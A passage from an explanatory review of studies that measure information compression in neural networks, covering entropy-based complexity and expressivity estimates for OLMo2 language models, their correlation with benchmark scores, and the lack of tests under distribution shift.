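Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tracked information measures as language models trained. Binning is impractical at this scale, so they used a softer version. They rescaled each activation vector to length 1 and compared it with a fixed set of random points on a sphere. They divided each vector among the points, giving nearer points larger shares. The average shares over many tokens form a probability distribution, and its entropy measures how widely the representations spread over the sphere.

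Conklin and colleagues used these entropies to calculate two quantities, which they averaged over all layers. "Complexity" is the information that the representations contain about the input tokens, and "expressivity" is the information they contain about the tokens that follow. They repeated the analysis with groups of two, three and four tokens. The estimates used 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text. Conklin and colleagues argue that the estimates are useful for comparing models on the same data, but do not claim to measure the true entropy.

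In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, expressivity and complexity both rose at first. Complexity then fell slowly for most of training, starting around when the loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version showed the same initial rise but never compressed much, and its ratio of expressivity to complexity slowly worsened.

Conklin and colleagues say the larger models approach optimal compression, meaning this ratio approaches 1. They note that the line they use as the optimum is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck limit. A model could therefore be as compressed as possible and still not reach the line.

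They then compared 47 open-weight models from six families, using the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

The last measure, preference information, used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred. It was the strongest predictor, but it doesn't measure compression. Training a model to follow instructions can increase its preference information while hardly changing its complexity, so the correlation may partly reflect how much instruction training each model had. On the instruction-following benchmark, preference information predicted the scores but the compression ratio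 did not.

The correlation of 0.52 is interesting because the researchers calculated the ratio from ordinary web text, without using the benchmarks. But benchmark scores don't measure the generalisation gap. The models also differed in training data, size and later training, any of which could affect both compression and performance, and models from the same family are not independent evidence.

Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping training when the ratio stops improving, or choosing the saved version of a model with the best ratio, but they leave testing these uses to future work. Calculating the ratio would take less compute than running a set of benchmarks. A direct test would compare saved versions from the same training run, since differences between 47 finished models don't show when to stop training any one of them.

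### Tests under distribution shift

None of these studies compared its compression measure with accuracy on the same task before and after a change of distribution. Nothnagel and Geiger, Kawaguchi and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used held-out data from the training distribution. The benchmarks in the language-model study differ from web text, but they measure each model's performance on new tasks, not how much its accuracy drops when the inputs change.

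The theorems do not fill this gap, because they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. If every cow in the training distribution stands on grass and every camel on sand, a layer that distinguishes only grass from sand gives the same outputs on that distribution as a layer that distinguishes only cows from camels. Each layer keeps 1 bit, and all their information quantities are equal, even though their outputs would differ for a cow on a beach.

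The regret has the same limitation, because each new block comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A measure that follows the gap closely also might not predict adversarial robustness, which in some networks appears long after test accuracy has levelled off.

The tissue classifiers that Teney and colleagues studied would make a good test, because they had similar test accuracy but performed very differently at a new hospital. A measure that could rank them by that performance without images from the new hospital would provide information that an ordinary validation set cannot.
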